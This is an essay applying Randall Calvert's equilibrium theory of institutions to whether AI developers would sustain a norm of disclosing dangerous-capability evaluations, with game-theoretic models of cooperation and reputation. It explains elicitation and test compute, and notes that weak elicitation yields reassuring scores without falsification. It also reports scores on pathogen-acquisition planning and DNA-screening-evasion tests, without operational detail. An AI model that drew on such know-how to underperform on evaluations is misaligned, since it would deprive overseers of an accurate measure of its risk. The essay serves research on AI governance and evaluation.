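# Calvert's definition of an institution and the disclosure of dangerous-capability evaluations by AI developers

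## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is and what a disclosure norm would require

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, run most of these tests themselves, usually before they release a model. Several publish the results in a long document called a system card or model card. They began doing so voluntarily, and a developer that publishes an alarming result takes a risk that a rival can avoid by not publishing its own.

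The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1995 that an institution is an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that nearly everyone has reason to follow as long as nearly everyone else does. Whether a norm of disclosing test results could be an institution in this sense depends on what the norm would require of developers. That depends on how the tests work, because a developer can run them well or badly, and someone who sees only the score often cannot tell which.

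### From threat model to threshold

Testers begin with a threat model, an account of who might use the AI model to do harm, by what steps, and where they would get stuck today. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, of practice among its member developers, describes three common ways to build a test from that account. Developers can compare the new model with an older one they have already judged safe enough to release. They can test for a single ability that experts regard as the bottleneck, such as carrying out laboratory protocols. Or they can simulate much of the attack by having one group of novices attempt it with the model and another without it, then comparing how often each group succeeds. A simulation gives more direct evidence than a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule), but it takes far more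 people and time.

The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to draw out a model's full ability. Developers train their released models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may score low on a weapons test because it refused, even if it has the ability. The Frontier Model Forum therefore considers it good practice to keep versions for testing that have fewer safety restrictions and sometimes extra training in the ability of concern. Testers should try about as hard as a realistic attacker would, and allow a margin for the better techniques people find in the months after a release.

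The amount of computing power a model can use during a test also affects the result, sometimes greatly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking tasks by how long a skilled human needs to complete them, and has estimated how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the estimate for the leading models rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the testers raise the limit from 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) to 50 million. No model could finish one simulated network attack, about 20 hours' work for a human expert, until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. On a medical benchmark, however, every model's performance levelled off within the usual limit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found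 large gains in several fields and warned that a fixed limit can understate models' capabilities by more as they advance. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further, arguing that a claim about capability that omits the elicitation describes only the set-up of a test.

It follows that a developer can obtain a reassuring score without falsifying anything. It need only try less hard.

Scoring and the comparison with a threshold come last, and here a real case helps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September. One of its threat models, CB-1, concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, whom a model might significantly help to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic ran three kinds of automated test for it, and took several of the scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards,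 because the ordinary version tended to refuse. The results were as follows:

- In two long tasks the model had to plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87.
- On a virology test that includes images, the model scored 0.58. Human experts averaged 0.221.
- In the last test the model had to design DNA fragments that would slip past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. It met all five criteria for one pathogen out of ten, and Anthropic's mark for even "low concern" is ten out of ten.

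Anthropic concluded that the model may cross the CB-1 threshold. It treats the model as though it does, automatically filtering dangerous exchanges and limiting who may use the less restricted version.

Deciding whether a model's scores put it over a threshold takes a good deal of judgement. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, and a model crosses it if it can stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists. In each of the two automated tests for CB-2, Mythos 5.1 reached at least one of Anthropic's marks for notable capability. Anthropic nonetheless decided that the model falls short, because experts who worked with it found that it offered few original ideas, made over-optimistic plans and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. The biologists' median rating of its help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The decision may well be right. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*,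 a commentary on the card for the next model in the series, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's identical decision about that model, but complained that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have changed it.

Crossing a threshold can mean extra work and delays for the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after Anthropic's, describes the first model the company has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Once OpenAI saw that the model might reach that level, it encrypted the stored copies, extended its monitoring, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new controls.

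### The four duties and their origins

A disclosure norm is a shared rule that each developer runs these evaluations and reports the results, including the unfavourable ones. Stated exactly, it lays four duties on every developer:

1. to test its frontier models for dangerous capabilities, with serious elicitation;
2. to report the results by a set time;
3. to report them completely and truthfully;
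4. to react to developers who do not do these things.

The duty to test grew out of company promises. In 2023 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy, a public protocol in which a developer explains how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The first was published that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish such protocols, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The companies did this voluntarily, but California and the European Union have since made parts of the practice a legal duty. Nine of the twelve policies cover when or how often the company will test, and only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities.

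Developers currently time the report to the model's release. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and, on a separate schedule, a risk report covering all its models. But release may be too late a deadline. OpenAI judged that Astra needed safeguards even for internal use, before any customer had it, and a government might reasonably want to know about such a model at that point.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed account of what a complete report should contain. It is a voluntary standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It concerns the quality of the report, not the test. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups. To meet them, a developer explains which threat the test bears on and what result would rule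 the danger in or out. It describes the questions and the grading, and names the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation methods. It reports typical scores with their margin of uncertainty, and either compares them with human experts' performance or explains why it has no comparison. Finally, it states its overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn that conclusion, and any notable disagreement over how to read the results.

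Small omissions can hide important differences. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) give an example in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* OpenAI tested its model o3 on a version of a virology test in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format, in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 35. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one. OpenAI's figures were accurate, but a reader would have concluded from them that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

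A separate worry is that developers might lie about their evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

The duty to react has the least basis in existing practice. METR's comparison of the twelve policies lists nine common elements, from capability thresholds to procedures for revising the policy, and none covers what a developer does when another developer fails to report. Yet if nobody reacts, a developer that fails to report faces no penalty from its rivals, and the other three duties depend on goodwill.

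### Three audiences

A developer can report to the public, a regulator or other developers. These audiences need different things from a report and can do different things with it.

Publication lets independent researchers check the reasoning and lets customers and journalists draw their own conclusions, but it also reaches people who want to build the weapon in question. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the published report, give them to an independent third party such as an AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Developers may also withhold information for competitive reasons. Anthropic removed many of its measures of how far AI speeds up its own research from the public version of its August 2026 risk report, calling them sensitive, and competitors would surely want to see them.

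A regulator, or another part of government, can receive information that the public cannot, and has the power to act on it. Before launching its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and what the models could do. At the government's request, it then released the models to a small group of trusted partners first and postponed the wider release. Confidential disclosure therefore spares a developer bad publicity but can still delay its products.

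Other developers mainly need to know whether a rival has complied. They have little need for the scientific detail, and they are the people a company least wants to give it to. If every developer reported only to its own government, the reports might serve public safety quite well, but developers wouldn't know whether the others had complied unless the government told them. That would be a serious gap in a norm that relies on developers reacting to one another.

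### Two developers and one choice

Whether developers would carry out these duties depends on their incentives, which can be described using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have an unflattering test result for a new model and must disclose or withhold it. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are made up for illustration.

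| | B discloses | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A withholds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both disclose, the public trusts the industry and neither company looks worse than the other, so each gets 3. If only A discloses, A alone gets bad headlines and gets 0, while B benefits from some of the trust A's candour earned and gets 4. If both withhold, trust is low and each gets 1.

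A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B discloses, A gets 3 from disclosing and 4 from withholding. If B withholds, A gets 0 from disclosing and 1 from withholding. Withholding is A's best response in both cases, and by the same reasoning it is B's. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The only equilibrium in this table is for both to withhold, although both would prefer that both disclose.

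Suppose instead that customers punish a company that hides what its rival reveals, reducing the payoff from withholding alone from 4 to 2. Each developer's best response to disclosure is then to disclose too, so mutual disclosure becomes an equilibrium. Mutual withholding also remains an equilibrium, because a developer that disclosed alone would still see its payoff fall from 1 to 0. A disclosure norm could therefore last once it existed, but it might never get started.

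Developers also face the choice more than once. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and its successor had a system card of its own by the middle of November. In a repeated game the players meet the same choice again and again, and each can make its next move depend on what the other did before. Go back to the original table and suppose that each developer discloses as long as the other always has, and withholds for ever after the first breach. Let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on the next period relative to this one. A developer that keeps disclosing receives

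3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A developer that withholds gets 4 once and 1 in every later period:

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

The first sum is at least as large as the second when δ is ⅓ or more. Developers who care even moderately about the next release would therefore disclose, even though the same payoffs ruled out disclosure in a single round.

That result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the injured developer will retaliate. Here it will, because withholding is the best response to a rival that withholds. The arrangement is therefore self-enforcing, meaning that the players' own incentives sustain it, including those of whoever does the punishing. The second assumption is that a breach comes to light. Anyone can see that a system card is missing, but a card that presents a weak test as a thorough one looks much like an honest card. In practice, there are also more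 than two developers, and they have no table of payoffs to consult. Given the payoffs they actually face, would a developer follow the norm while the others do?

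## Calvert's definition of an institution

In "Rational Actors, Equilibrium, and Social Institutions" (in *Explaining Social Institutions*, edited by Jack Knight and Itai Sened, 1995, pp. 57–93), Calvert defines an institution as "an equilibrium of behavior in an underlying game". It must also be "rational for nearly every individual to almost always adhere" to what the institution prescribes, so long as nearly everyone else does. Much of the difficulty in applying the definition to AI developers comes from the words "nearly" and "almost".

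### Three accounts of why people follow rules

Calvert compares three approaches to institutions, and they differ over why anyone keeps to a rule.

One approach treats institutions as preferences. People follow the rule because upbringing, training or conviction has made them want to. A safety researcher who thinks it wrong to hide a dangerous result needs no threat or reward to report it. This is surely part of the explanation, but on its own it can account for any behavior, because one can always say afterwards that people did what they wanted. It also gives no way to predict how much people will sacrifice for a preference before they stop acting on it. A company also has owners, competitors and a budget, so its conduct depends on more than its researchers' convictions.

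Another approach treats institutions as constraints. The economic historian Douglass North called them the rules of the game in a society. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle took a similar view in 1979, holding a legislature's procedures fixed and working out what members with given preferences would do under them. In *The Rules of the Game*, Shepsle (2016) noted that this approach does not explain where the rules come from, why they last, or why anyone obeys them.

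Calvert's complaint is about why people obey rules. In a mathematical game, players can choose only among the listed moves, so they cannot break the rules as real people can. If people obey a rule because someone would punish them for breaking it, the punisher also has a choice and needs a reason to punish. Adding a rule that punishers must punish raises the same question about whoever enforces that rule.

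Shepsle recounts a good example from the US Congress. In January 1890 Democrats in the House of Representatives were blocking business by staying silent at roll calls, so that too few members appeared to be present. The Speaker, Thomas Reed, had the doors locked and told the clerk to count the silent members as present. The standing rules did not provide for this, but a majority backed Reed. In February the House wrote the practice into its rules, so anyone who had treated the January rules as fixed would have predicted the wrong outcome.

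Calvert, like the economist Andrew Schotter, treats institutions as equilibria. This approach first removes the rules from the description of the game. That leaves only physical reality, in which people act and nature responds, according to a passage from Calvert quoted in Greif and Laitin's *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (2004). Offices, statutes and penalties must then be described as things people do and expect one another to do. There is "no separate animal that we can identify as an institution", Calvert writes. Shepsle's *Rational Choice Institutionalism* (2005) illustrates the idea with children playing baseball beside a creek. A ball hit into the water may be worth one extra base, but it counts as a home run if the child who owns the bat and ball wants it to and will otherwise go home.

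Laws in California and the European Union now require parts of the disclosure norm. For Calvert, a fine matters only so far as officials would really impose it, and the officials are players too. On the view that institutions are constraints, by contrast, a legal duty more or less settles what developers will do. *Institutions, rules, and equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala 2014) gives two examples of practice differing from the law. A French law of 1799 forbade women to wear trousers and was still unrepealed in 2010, long after anyone had tried to apply it. On many North American highways with a limit of 65 miles per hour, the effective limit is about 75, because the police have little reason to chase drivers who are slightly over. A legal duty to report test results could likewise require less in practice than its text does.

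Taking rules as given can still be sensible. Diermeier and Krehbiel (2003), in *Institutionalism as a Methodology*, distinguish theories that study the effects of existing institutions from theories that try to explain the institutions themselves. A lawyer advising a developer on what it must publish can start from the statute, but someone who wants to know whether developers would keep to a disclosure norm cannot assume that they do.

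### Two requirements and three test cases

Calvert's definition contains two requirements that are easy to confuse. The dependence requirement is that people's actions must depend on what others have done or how others will react. The adherence requirement, expressed by the phrase "nearly every individual", is that following the pattern must be rational for almost everyone, almost always, while almost everyone else follows it.

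Calvert's own cases show why both are necessary. In these cases, the members of a group repeatedly meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma at each meeting. This game has the same structure as the first table above, with refusing to cooperate ("defecting") in place of withholding.

Suppose first that everyone defects at every meeting. This is an equilibrium, since anyone who cooperated would lose now and gain nothing later. It meets the adherence requirement but not the dependence requirement, because nobody looks at a partner's record or expects to influence anyone's next move. Hindriks and Guala also deny that mutual defection is an institution, on the similar grounds that each player can follow the rule "defect" without considering the other.

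If members practise reciprocity within pairs, each cooperates with a partner who cooperated at their last meeting and defects against one who did not. Conduct then depends on what others have done, and following the pattern is rational for each member if the players care enough about the future and the same two people meet often enough. This meets both requirements, but rather thinly, because the group is a collection of separate two-person arrangements. If C cheats D, that does not affect how A treats C. The equivalent among developers would be pairs of companies that exchange test results privately, with each company stopping if the other does. Such pairs could exist throughout the industry without an industry norm.

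In the third case the whole group punishes. A member who cheats one partner faces defection from later partners too, including people with no grievance of their own. What A does to B now depends on how B treated C. The adherence requirement also matters more, because the strength of the threat depends on how many members are prepared to carry it out. If most of them stopped punishing cheaters, members would gain by cheating. The fourth duty in the disclosure norm, to react to developers who break it, requires this kind of group punishment. Group punishment is more demanding than reciprocity because A has to learn what happened between B and C and have some reason to care.

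### The condition in symbols

Let *n* be the number of developers. The compliance advantage, A(k), is a developer's payoff from disclosing minus its payoff from not disclosing when *k* of the other *n* − 1 developers disclose. The payoffs include immediate press coverage and later consequences, such as the reactions of rivals and customers. Disclosing is a best response whenever A(k) is at least zero.

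For universal disclosure to be an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, it is enough that

A(n − 1) ≥ 0 for every developer.

In other words, nobody would gain by being the only one to stop. The adherence requirement covers more situations, because "nearly all" the others may be complying when all of them are, and also when a few are not. If *m* is the largest number of holdouts that still leaves "nearly all" complying, the condition becomes

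A(n − 1) ≥ 0, A(n − 2) ≥ 0, …, A(n − 1 − m) ≥ 0 for nearly every developer.

If there are nine developers and one may hold out, A(8) and A(7) must both be at least zero for nearly all of them.

An arrangement can pass the ordinary test and fail this one. Suppose the public trusts the industry only while all nine developers disclose. While they all do, each has a strong reason to continue, since stopping would destroy the trust it benefits from. Once one developer stops, that trust is gone, and disclosure brings the other eight only bad publicity. Universal disclosure is therefore an equilibrium, because A(8) is positive, but it collapses if one developer stops, because A(7) is negative.

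The repeated game in the previous section has the same weakness when extended to a larger group without changing the strategy. If nine developers all withheld forever after the first breach, a single company that never disclosed would end disclosure for everyone. The threat is enough to keep developers disclosing while nobody breaks the norm, but it is useless against a company that breaks it anyway. To survive a holdout, a norm needs a penalty that falls on the holdout and leaves the others with a reason to keep disclosing.

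In another respect, Calvert's definition requires less than an ordinary equilibrium of universal disclosure. Only "nearly every" individual must find it rational to adhere, so A(k) may be negative for one or two of them. This makes the extra conditions matter more. If one of nine developers would rather not disclose, each of the other eight sees only seven others disclosing, so its decision depends on A(7), not A(8).

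### How many are "nearly all"?

Calvert's wording does not set a percentage for compliance. This hardly matters in a large population. If 100,000 of a country's ten million drivers ignore the speed limit, 99 per cent still observe it and the other drivers will scarcely notice. Among nine developers, however, one holdout is 11 per cent of the group and two are 22 per cent, so the highest possible compliance short of 100 per cent is 89 per cent.

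The figure also depends on which companies are counted. One holdout would be 8 per cent of the twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. Including smaller developers would make the same holdout look less important without changing its effect on the rest.

A headcount may be the wrong measure, because A(k) treats the other developers as interchangeable and they are not. A holdout with the most capable model or most of the customers could tempt the others to stop disclosing in a way that a minor company could not. The group is small enough to consider each developer in turn, instead of using percentages, and ask whether the rest would still want to disclose if that developer stopped. If the answer is yes for all of them, it is reasonable to say that the norm would hold while nearly all comply. If the answer is no for one large company, the norm depends on that company, whatever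 percentage of the others comply.

"Almost always" raises a similar problem. A developer that releases four models in a year and publishes nothing about one of them has complied 75 per cent of the time. Shepsle (2016) observes that institutions often survive small violations, as when a police officer ignores a car doing 40 in a 35 zone, but also distinguishes breaking a rule from suspending or amending it by an agreed procedure. A company that postpones a report under an exception its rivals accept has not obviously broken the norm, whereas one that fails to produce the report has. If its rivals tolerate that failure, they may begin to expect the same leniency.

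### The developer who would disclose anyway

Suppose that, for some developer, A(k) is above zero at every *k* from 0 to *n* − 1, so that it would disclose however many others did. Its customers might insist on seeing test results, or its founders might have promised to publish them. By the dependence requirement, this developer is not following an institution. If all developers were like it, universal disclosure would be a very stable equilibrium, but as with universal defection, no developer would be acting because of what the others did.

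A company that discloses regardless of what others do is better for safety than one watching for an excuse to stop. But when each company has only its own private reason to disclose, a company that loses its reason will stop, whereas in an institution the other companies' conduct would give it a reason to reconsider.

Whether a legal duty to report meets Calvert's definition of an institution can depend on who counts as a player. If officials would fine any developer that failed to report, whatever the others did, A(k) might be positive for every k, and there would be no institution in a game with only the developers. But the officials' conduct depends on what developers do, and the developers' conduct depends on what they expect of the officials. The legal duty could therefore meet the definition in a larger game that includes both.

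Under Calvert's definition, published system cards are weak evidence of an institution, because the same cards would appear if every developer were acting for its own reasons. Better evidence would be that a developer changed its practice because a rival had changed its own, or treated a rival differently for failing to report.

### Objections to institutions as equilibria

Not everyone accepts Calvert's view that an institution is an equilibrium. *On defining institutions* defends a broad definition of institutions as systems of rules, including organisations. Hindriks and Guala take a middle position. They agree with Calvert that a rule nobody has reason to follow is hardly an institution, but they think a definition based on equilibrium alone is too broad. They give the example of male speckled wood butterflies, which compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor. A male that enters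 an occupied patch nearly always loses a brief skirmish and leaves. The butterflies' strategies form an equilibrium, and each insect's conduct depends on who arrived first, yet few people would say that butterflies have property law. Hindriks and Guala argue that the butterflies lack a representation of the pattern, whereas humans can put a rule into words, argue about it and invent a different one. They therefore define institutions as rules in equilibrium, where the rule describes what each person is to do and the equilibrium explains why people do it.

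Calvert's approach can accommodate this with little change, and the addition improves its treatment of disclosure. Counting how many developers comply requires some agreement about what compliance means. OpenAI's virology score for o3 was accurate, but its format hid the model's improvement. Whether this was full disclosure depends on the rule, and information about payoffs can't settle it. Written standards such as STREAM supply some of the necessary rules. Hindriks and Guala also point out that a name can stand for a bundle of rules. Calling land someone's property conveys both how they acquired it and what they may do with it. One could in principle spell out the rules each time, but the word saves effort. "Compliant developer" could become such a term if it came to mean both that a company had reported properly and that others should treat it accordingly.

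The two-developer example is a stag hunt when customers punish concealment. Hindriks and Guala hold that only the cooperative one of a stag hunt's two equilibria is an institution, because a player who takes the safe option is sure of a minimum payoff and need not consider what the other player will do. That seems too quick. A developer that expected its rival to disclose would get 3 by disclosing and only 2 by withholding, so it has a reason to consider what its rival will do.

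Greif and Laitin raise a different difficulty. Institutions do decay from within, but if following an institution is everyone's best response, nobody inside it has a reason to change, and every change must come from outside. They explain internal decay through quasi-parameters, conditions that an institution slowly alters although people treat them as fixed from day to day. An institution reinforces itself if these changes make it rational to follow in a wider range of circumstances, and undermines itself if they narrow the range. In their comparison of Venice and Genoa, both cities had political regimes that were in equilibrium, but Genoa's undermined itself and the city slid into civil war. Such decay can go unnoticed for a long time because people have limited knowledge and attention, and even those who notice it may be unable to coordinate on anything new. Greif and Laitin therefore define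 an institution as a system of norms, beliefs, organisations and rules rather than as an equilibrium, which they treat as a tool for studying it.

A(k) can change while behaviour stays the same. Customers might gradually come to expect published reports, which would raise A(k) and strengthen the norm. Or the reports might lower A(k) by giving rivals useful hints and journalists a steady supply of alarming stories. Developers would keep disclosing until A(k) fell below zero, and then they could stop quite suddenly. One therefore needs to establish both that the condition holds today and, at least roughly, which way A(k) is moving.

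In *Explaining Institutional Change*, Aydinonat and Ylikoski (2021) admire the idea of quasi-parameters but think it remains too abstract to explain change from within. They trace part of the problem to equilibrium theorists' tendency to treat all players as alike and to assume that everyone knows what the rule requires. The second assumption is especially doubtful for disclosure. A developer can interpret "serious elicitation" a little more loosely with each model, and its rivals can follow, without anyone deciding to break the norm or any report appearing late.

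Shepsle also mentions the problem, identified by the political scientist William Riker, that there may be no equilibrium. Suppose three developers vote on whether reports should go to the public, a regulator or the other developers. One majority could prefer the public to the regulator, a second could prefer the regulator to the other developers, and a third could prefer the other developers to the public. Whichever rule they chose, two of the three would want to replace it. This could well make a disclosure norm hard to draft, but it is less of a threat to an existing norm, because each company decides for itself whether to comply, without a vote.

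The most damaging charge against the approach is that it explains nothing. *Is Game Theory of Any Value for the Historical Analysis of Institutions?* makes this charge against Greif's historical work. It argues that once a theorist may appeal to norms, beliefs and culture as well as money, the only claim left is that people did what seemed best to them, which would fit almost any behaviour. Hédoin (2017), in *History, Analytic Narratives and the Rules-in-Equilibrium View of Institutions*, also discusses the suspicion that the approach is circular, because the institution is often both part of what the theorist wants to explain and part of the explanation.

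Hédoin replies that the circle need not be vicious if the model has consequences that one can check against further evidence. One example is a study by Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast of the medieval trade fairs of Champagne, where merchants dealt with strangers and no state enforced their contracts. Their first model showed that, under plausible assumptions about what traders knew, reputation alone would not have kept them honest. A second model added a judge who kept records of past conduct and answered traders' questions about it, and in that model honesty was an equilibrium. Historians could then look for evidence of such a record-keeper's activities.

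To explain disclosure, one needs evidence about A(k) beyond the disclosures themselves, such as evidence about lost sales, delayed releases, customers' demands and rivals' reactions. Concluding that A(k) must be positive because developers publish system cards only redescribes the fact that they publish them. With independent evidence, A(k) yields predictions that could fail, for instance that the other developers would carry on disclosing if a particular company stopped.

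### Origins and harmful institutions

Calvert concedes that the approach does not explain how institutions emerge. It can identify patterns that would last once people had adopted them, but several such patterns may be possible, and the definition does not determine which one a group will reach. In the stag hunt above, A(1) is 1 and A(0) is −1, so neither developer would disclose first. A move from mutual withholding to mutual disclosure would need a further explanation, perhaps a company that disclosed for its own reasons, a summit at which several developers promised disclosure at once, or a law.

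Calvert also accepts that institutions can be harmful. The definition concerns what people have reason to keep doing, and they may have reason to keep doing something that hurts outsiders or even themselves. For example, developers could agree to keep alarming results quiet and stop sharing security information with any company that published its results. If each developer did better by staying silent when nearly all the others enforced the silence, this practice would be an institution in the same sense that a disclosure norm might be.

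## Calvert's model of how a group sustains cooperation

Calvert's three test cases come from a formal model in the same chapter, which he uses to work out how patient people must be for a group to keep cooperating. Members who know only how others have treated them need a great deal of patience. They need much less if they also hear how everyone else has been treated, provided this news is easy to get.

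The model has N players. In each period, the players are paired at random, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma once. One player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | −β |
| **Player defects** | α | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma as long as α is greater than 1 and β is positive. The usual further assumption, that α − β is less than 2, ensures that two partners do better by always cooperating than by taking turns cheating each other. In the examples below, α is 2 and β is 1.5.

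### Pairs who keep their own accounts

Suppose first that players know only what happened in their own meetings. Each pair starts by cooperating. If one partner cheats, the cheater must make amends at their next meeting by cooperating while the other defects. After that, both cooperate again.

A player may wait a long time to meet the same partner again. In a group of ten, the chance of meeting that partner in the next period is only one in nine. A longer wait weakens the threat of punishment, so the threat depends on how much weight the player puts on the next *meeting* with this partner. Calvert calls this weight γ.

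Calvert (1998), in *Establishing Cooperation Without Pre-Play Communication*, gives a short proof of the formula. Let p be the chance that two players meet in any given period. The chance that their next meeting comes exactly t periods from now is (1 − p)^(t−1) × p, and a payoff received then is worth δ^t of its face value. Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible t gives

γ = δp / (1 − δ(1 − p)).

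With random pairing p is 1/(N − 1), and the formula becomes

γ = δ / (N − 1 − δ(N − 2)).

With two players γ is simply δ. With ten players and a δ of 0.9, γ is only 0.5.

Calvert's Theorem 1 sets two conditions for cooperation within pairs to be an equilibrium. A player who cheats gets α instead of 1 now and −β instead of 1 at the next meeting. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if α − 1 ≤ γ(1 + β), or

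γ ≥ (α − 1)/(β + 1).

A player who has cheated must also be willing to make amends. Doing so means −β now and 1 at the next meeting. Putting it off means 0 now and −β at the next meeting. Making amends at once is at least as good if

γ ≥ β/(1 + β).

With the example payoffs, the first condition requires a γ of 0.4 and the second 0.6, so making amends takes more patience than staying honest. A γ of 0.6 corresponds to a δ of about 0.93 in a group of 10, 0.98 in a group of 30 and 0.993 in a group of 100. Players in the largest group would have to care about the next period almost as much as this one.

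All this assumes that the pair has already begun to cooperate. In the 1998 draft paper, Calvert considers how two players might begin when neither knows whether the other has anything to gain from cooperating. If one player goes first and the partner turns out to be unwilling, the first mover loses β and the attempt ends. A willing partner apologises at the next meeting by cooperating while the first mover defects, and then both cooperate for good. If the two meet in every period, δ is 0.8 and a player does not expect the other to go first, going first is worthwhile when the chance of a willing partner is at least 31 per cent. This threshold is quite low, and it falls as players become more patient.

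### Reports to everyone

Players can do much better if they know how a new partner treated their previous partner. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, prove this when the information is free. The conditions are those of Calvert's Theorem 1, with δ in place of γ. With the example payoffs, a δ of 0.6 is therefore enough to sustain cooperation, however large the group is and however rarely any two members meet.

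In a prisoner's dilemma, A has an incentive to punish C for cheating B, because A earns α by defecting while C cooperates to make amends. Milgrom and colleagues add that a player who fails to punish when the rules require it becomes liable to punishment, which gives A a reason to punish C in other games too.

An arrangement like this can also survive a holdout, which the grim threat to withhold cooperation forever cannot. Suppose one of ten players always defects and never makes amends. The other nine defect against that player and keep cooperating among themselves. Each of them earns nothing in one meeting out of nine, so a good reputation is worth slightly less, and the lowest δ at which the arrangement works rises from 0.6 to about 0.63. With two holdouts it is 0.66, and with three it is 0.69. If players are a little more patient than the minimum, the arrangement therefore meets Calvert's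 adherence requirement as well as the ordinary test for an equilibrium.

In Calvert's Theorem 2 the players have to supply the information themselves, and every message costs its sender an amount c. A period then goes like this:

1. Chance pairs the players, and each looks up the latest reports about the partner.
2. If neither has an offence outstanding, both cooperate. If one has, the offender cooperates and the other defects, which clears the offender's record.
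3. Each player tells everyone who was not there what happened.

Reporting is a burden on the sender and mostly helps other players, so players need a reason to do it. The simplest way to give them one is to treat a player who sends no reports as a cheater.

A player sends N − 2 messages per period, one to each absent member. Write m for their total cost, (N − 2)c. An offender who makes amends loses β + m now and earns 1 − m in every later period, while one who gives up on the group earns nothing and sends nothing. Making amends is worthwhile if

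δ ≥ (β + m)/(1 + β).

When c is 0.01, messages reduce each player's payoff per period by 0.08 in a group of 10, 0.28 in a group of 30, and 0.98 in a group of 100. The reduction in the group of 100 is nearly the whole gain from cooperating.

### Reports to a director

In Theorem 3, a central record kept by one player, whom Calvert calls the director, replaces most of these messages. Before each meeting, a player asks the director whether their partner has an outstanding offence, and afterwards tells the director what happened. The rules about cooperating and making amends stay the same. An ordinary player sends two messages per period, whatever the size of the group.

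The lowest workable δ still varies a little with N, because the director is also somebody's partner. Assume, to be cautious, that an offender can go on dealing with the director on separate terms. Losing one's good name then costs only the meetings with everybody else, which make up (N − 2)/(N − 1) of the total. Making amends costs β and one message, so the condition becomes

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (β + c)/(1 − 2c) × (N − 1)/(N − 2).

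Working out all three cases for the example payoffs gives these minimum values of δ.

| Players | No communication | Reports to everyone | Reports to a director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.931 | 0.632 | 0.634 |
| 30 | 0.978 | 0.712 | 0.615 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.609 |

In a group of ten, the two systems of reporting work about equally well. The gap of 0.002 comes from how the calculation counts messages, and a slightly different count would reverse it. In a group of 30, reporting to a director has a clear advantage. In a group of 100, reporting to everyone is hardly better than not communicating at all, while reporting to a director still requires only about 0.61.

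The table leaves out the director's own costs. If an answer costs as much as a question, the director of a group of 100 spends about 1 per period on answers, which is all a player can earn by cooperating. Somebody would have to pay the director, who would then have a reason to keep the position and perhaps to abuse it.

### The medieval law merchant

Milgrom and colleagues' model of the Champagne fairs includes a paid record-keeper of this kind, a judge called the law merchant. Before a deal, a trader can pay the judge a fee, Q, to ask whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. A trader who paid for the query and was then cheated can appeal, at a cost of C. The judge awards damages, J, but cannot collect them. A cheat who refuses to pay goes on the record, and later partners will not deal honestly with that person.

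The authors show that traders will do all of this willingly if

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C),

where f(J) is what it costs the cheat to hand over J. The left side is the value of future honest trade, which must be large enough to make the cheat pay up. The right side ensures that damages cancel the profit from cheating and cover the victim's costs of appealing. Without that last part victims wouldn't bother to complain, and the record would stay empty.

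The system can work despite surprisingly high costs. In one of the paper's examples, cheating pays seven times as much as an honest deal, a query costs a third of the honest profit, an appeal costs three times that profit, and half of any damages is lost in the transfer. A δ of 0.9 is still enough to sustain cooperation. With α at 2, a query cost of 0.01, and low costs for appeals and transfers, a δ of about 0.50 is enough. This threshold is lower than in Calvert's versions because the offender pays damages of 1 rather than losing 1.5 to a partner.

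Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, points out how little information traders need. They only have to know whether a partner has an outstanding judgment, not the partner's history, and a cheat who pays the judgment gets a clean slate.

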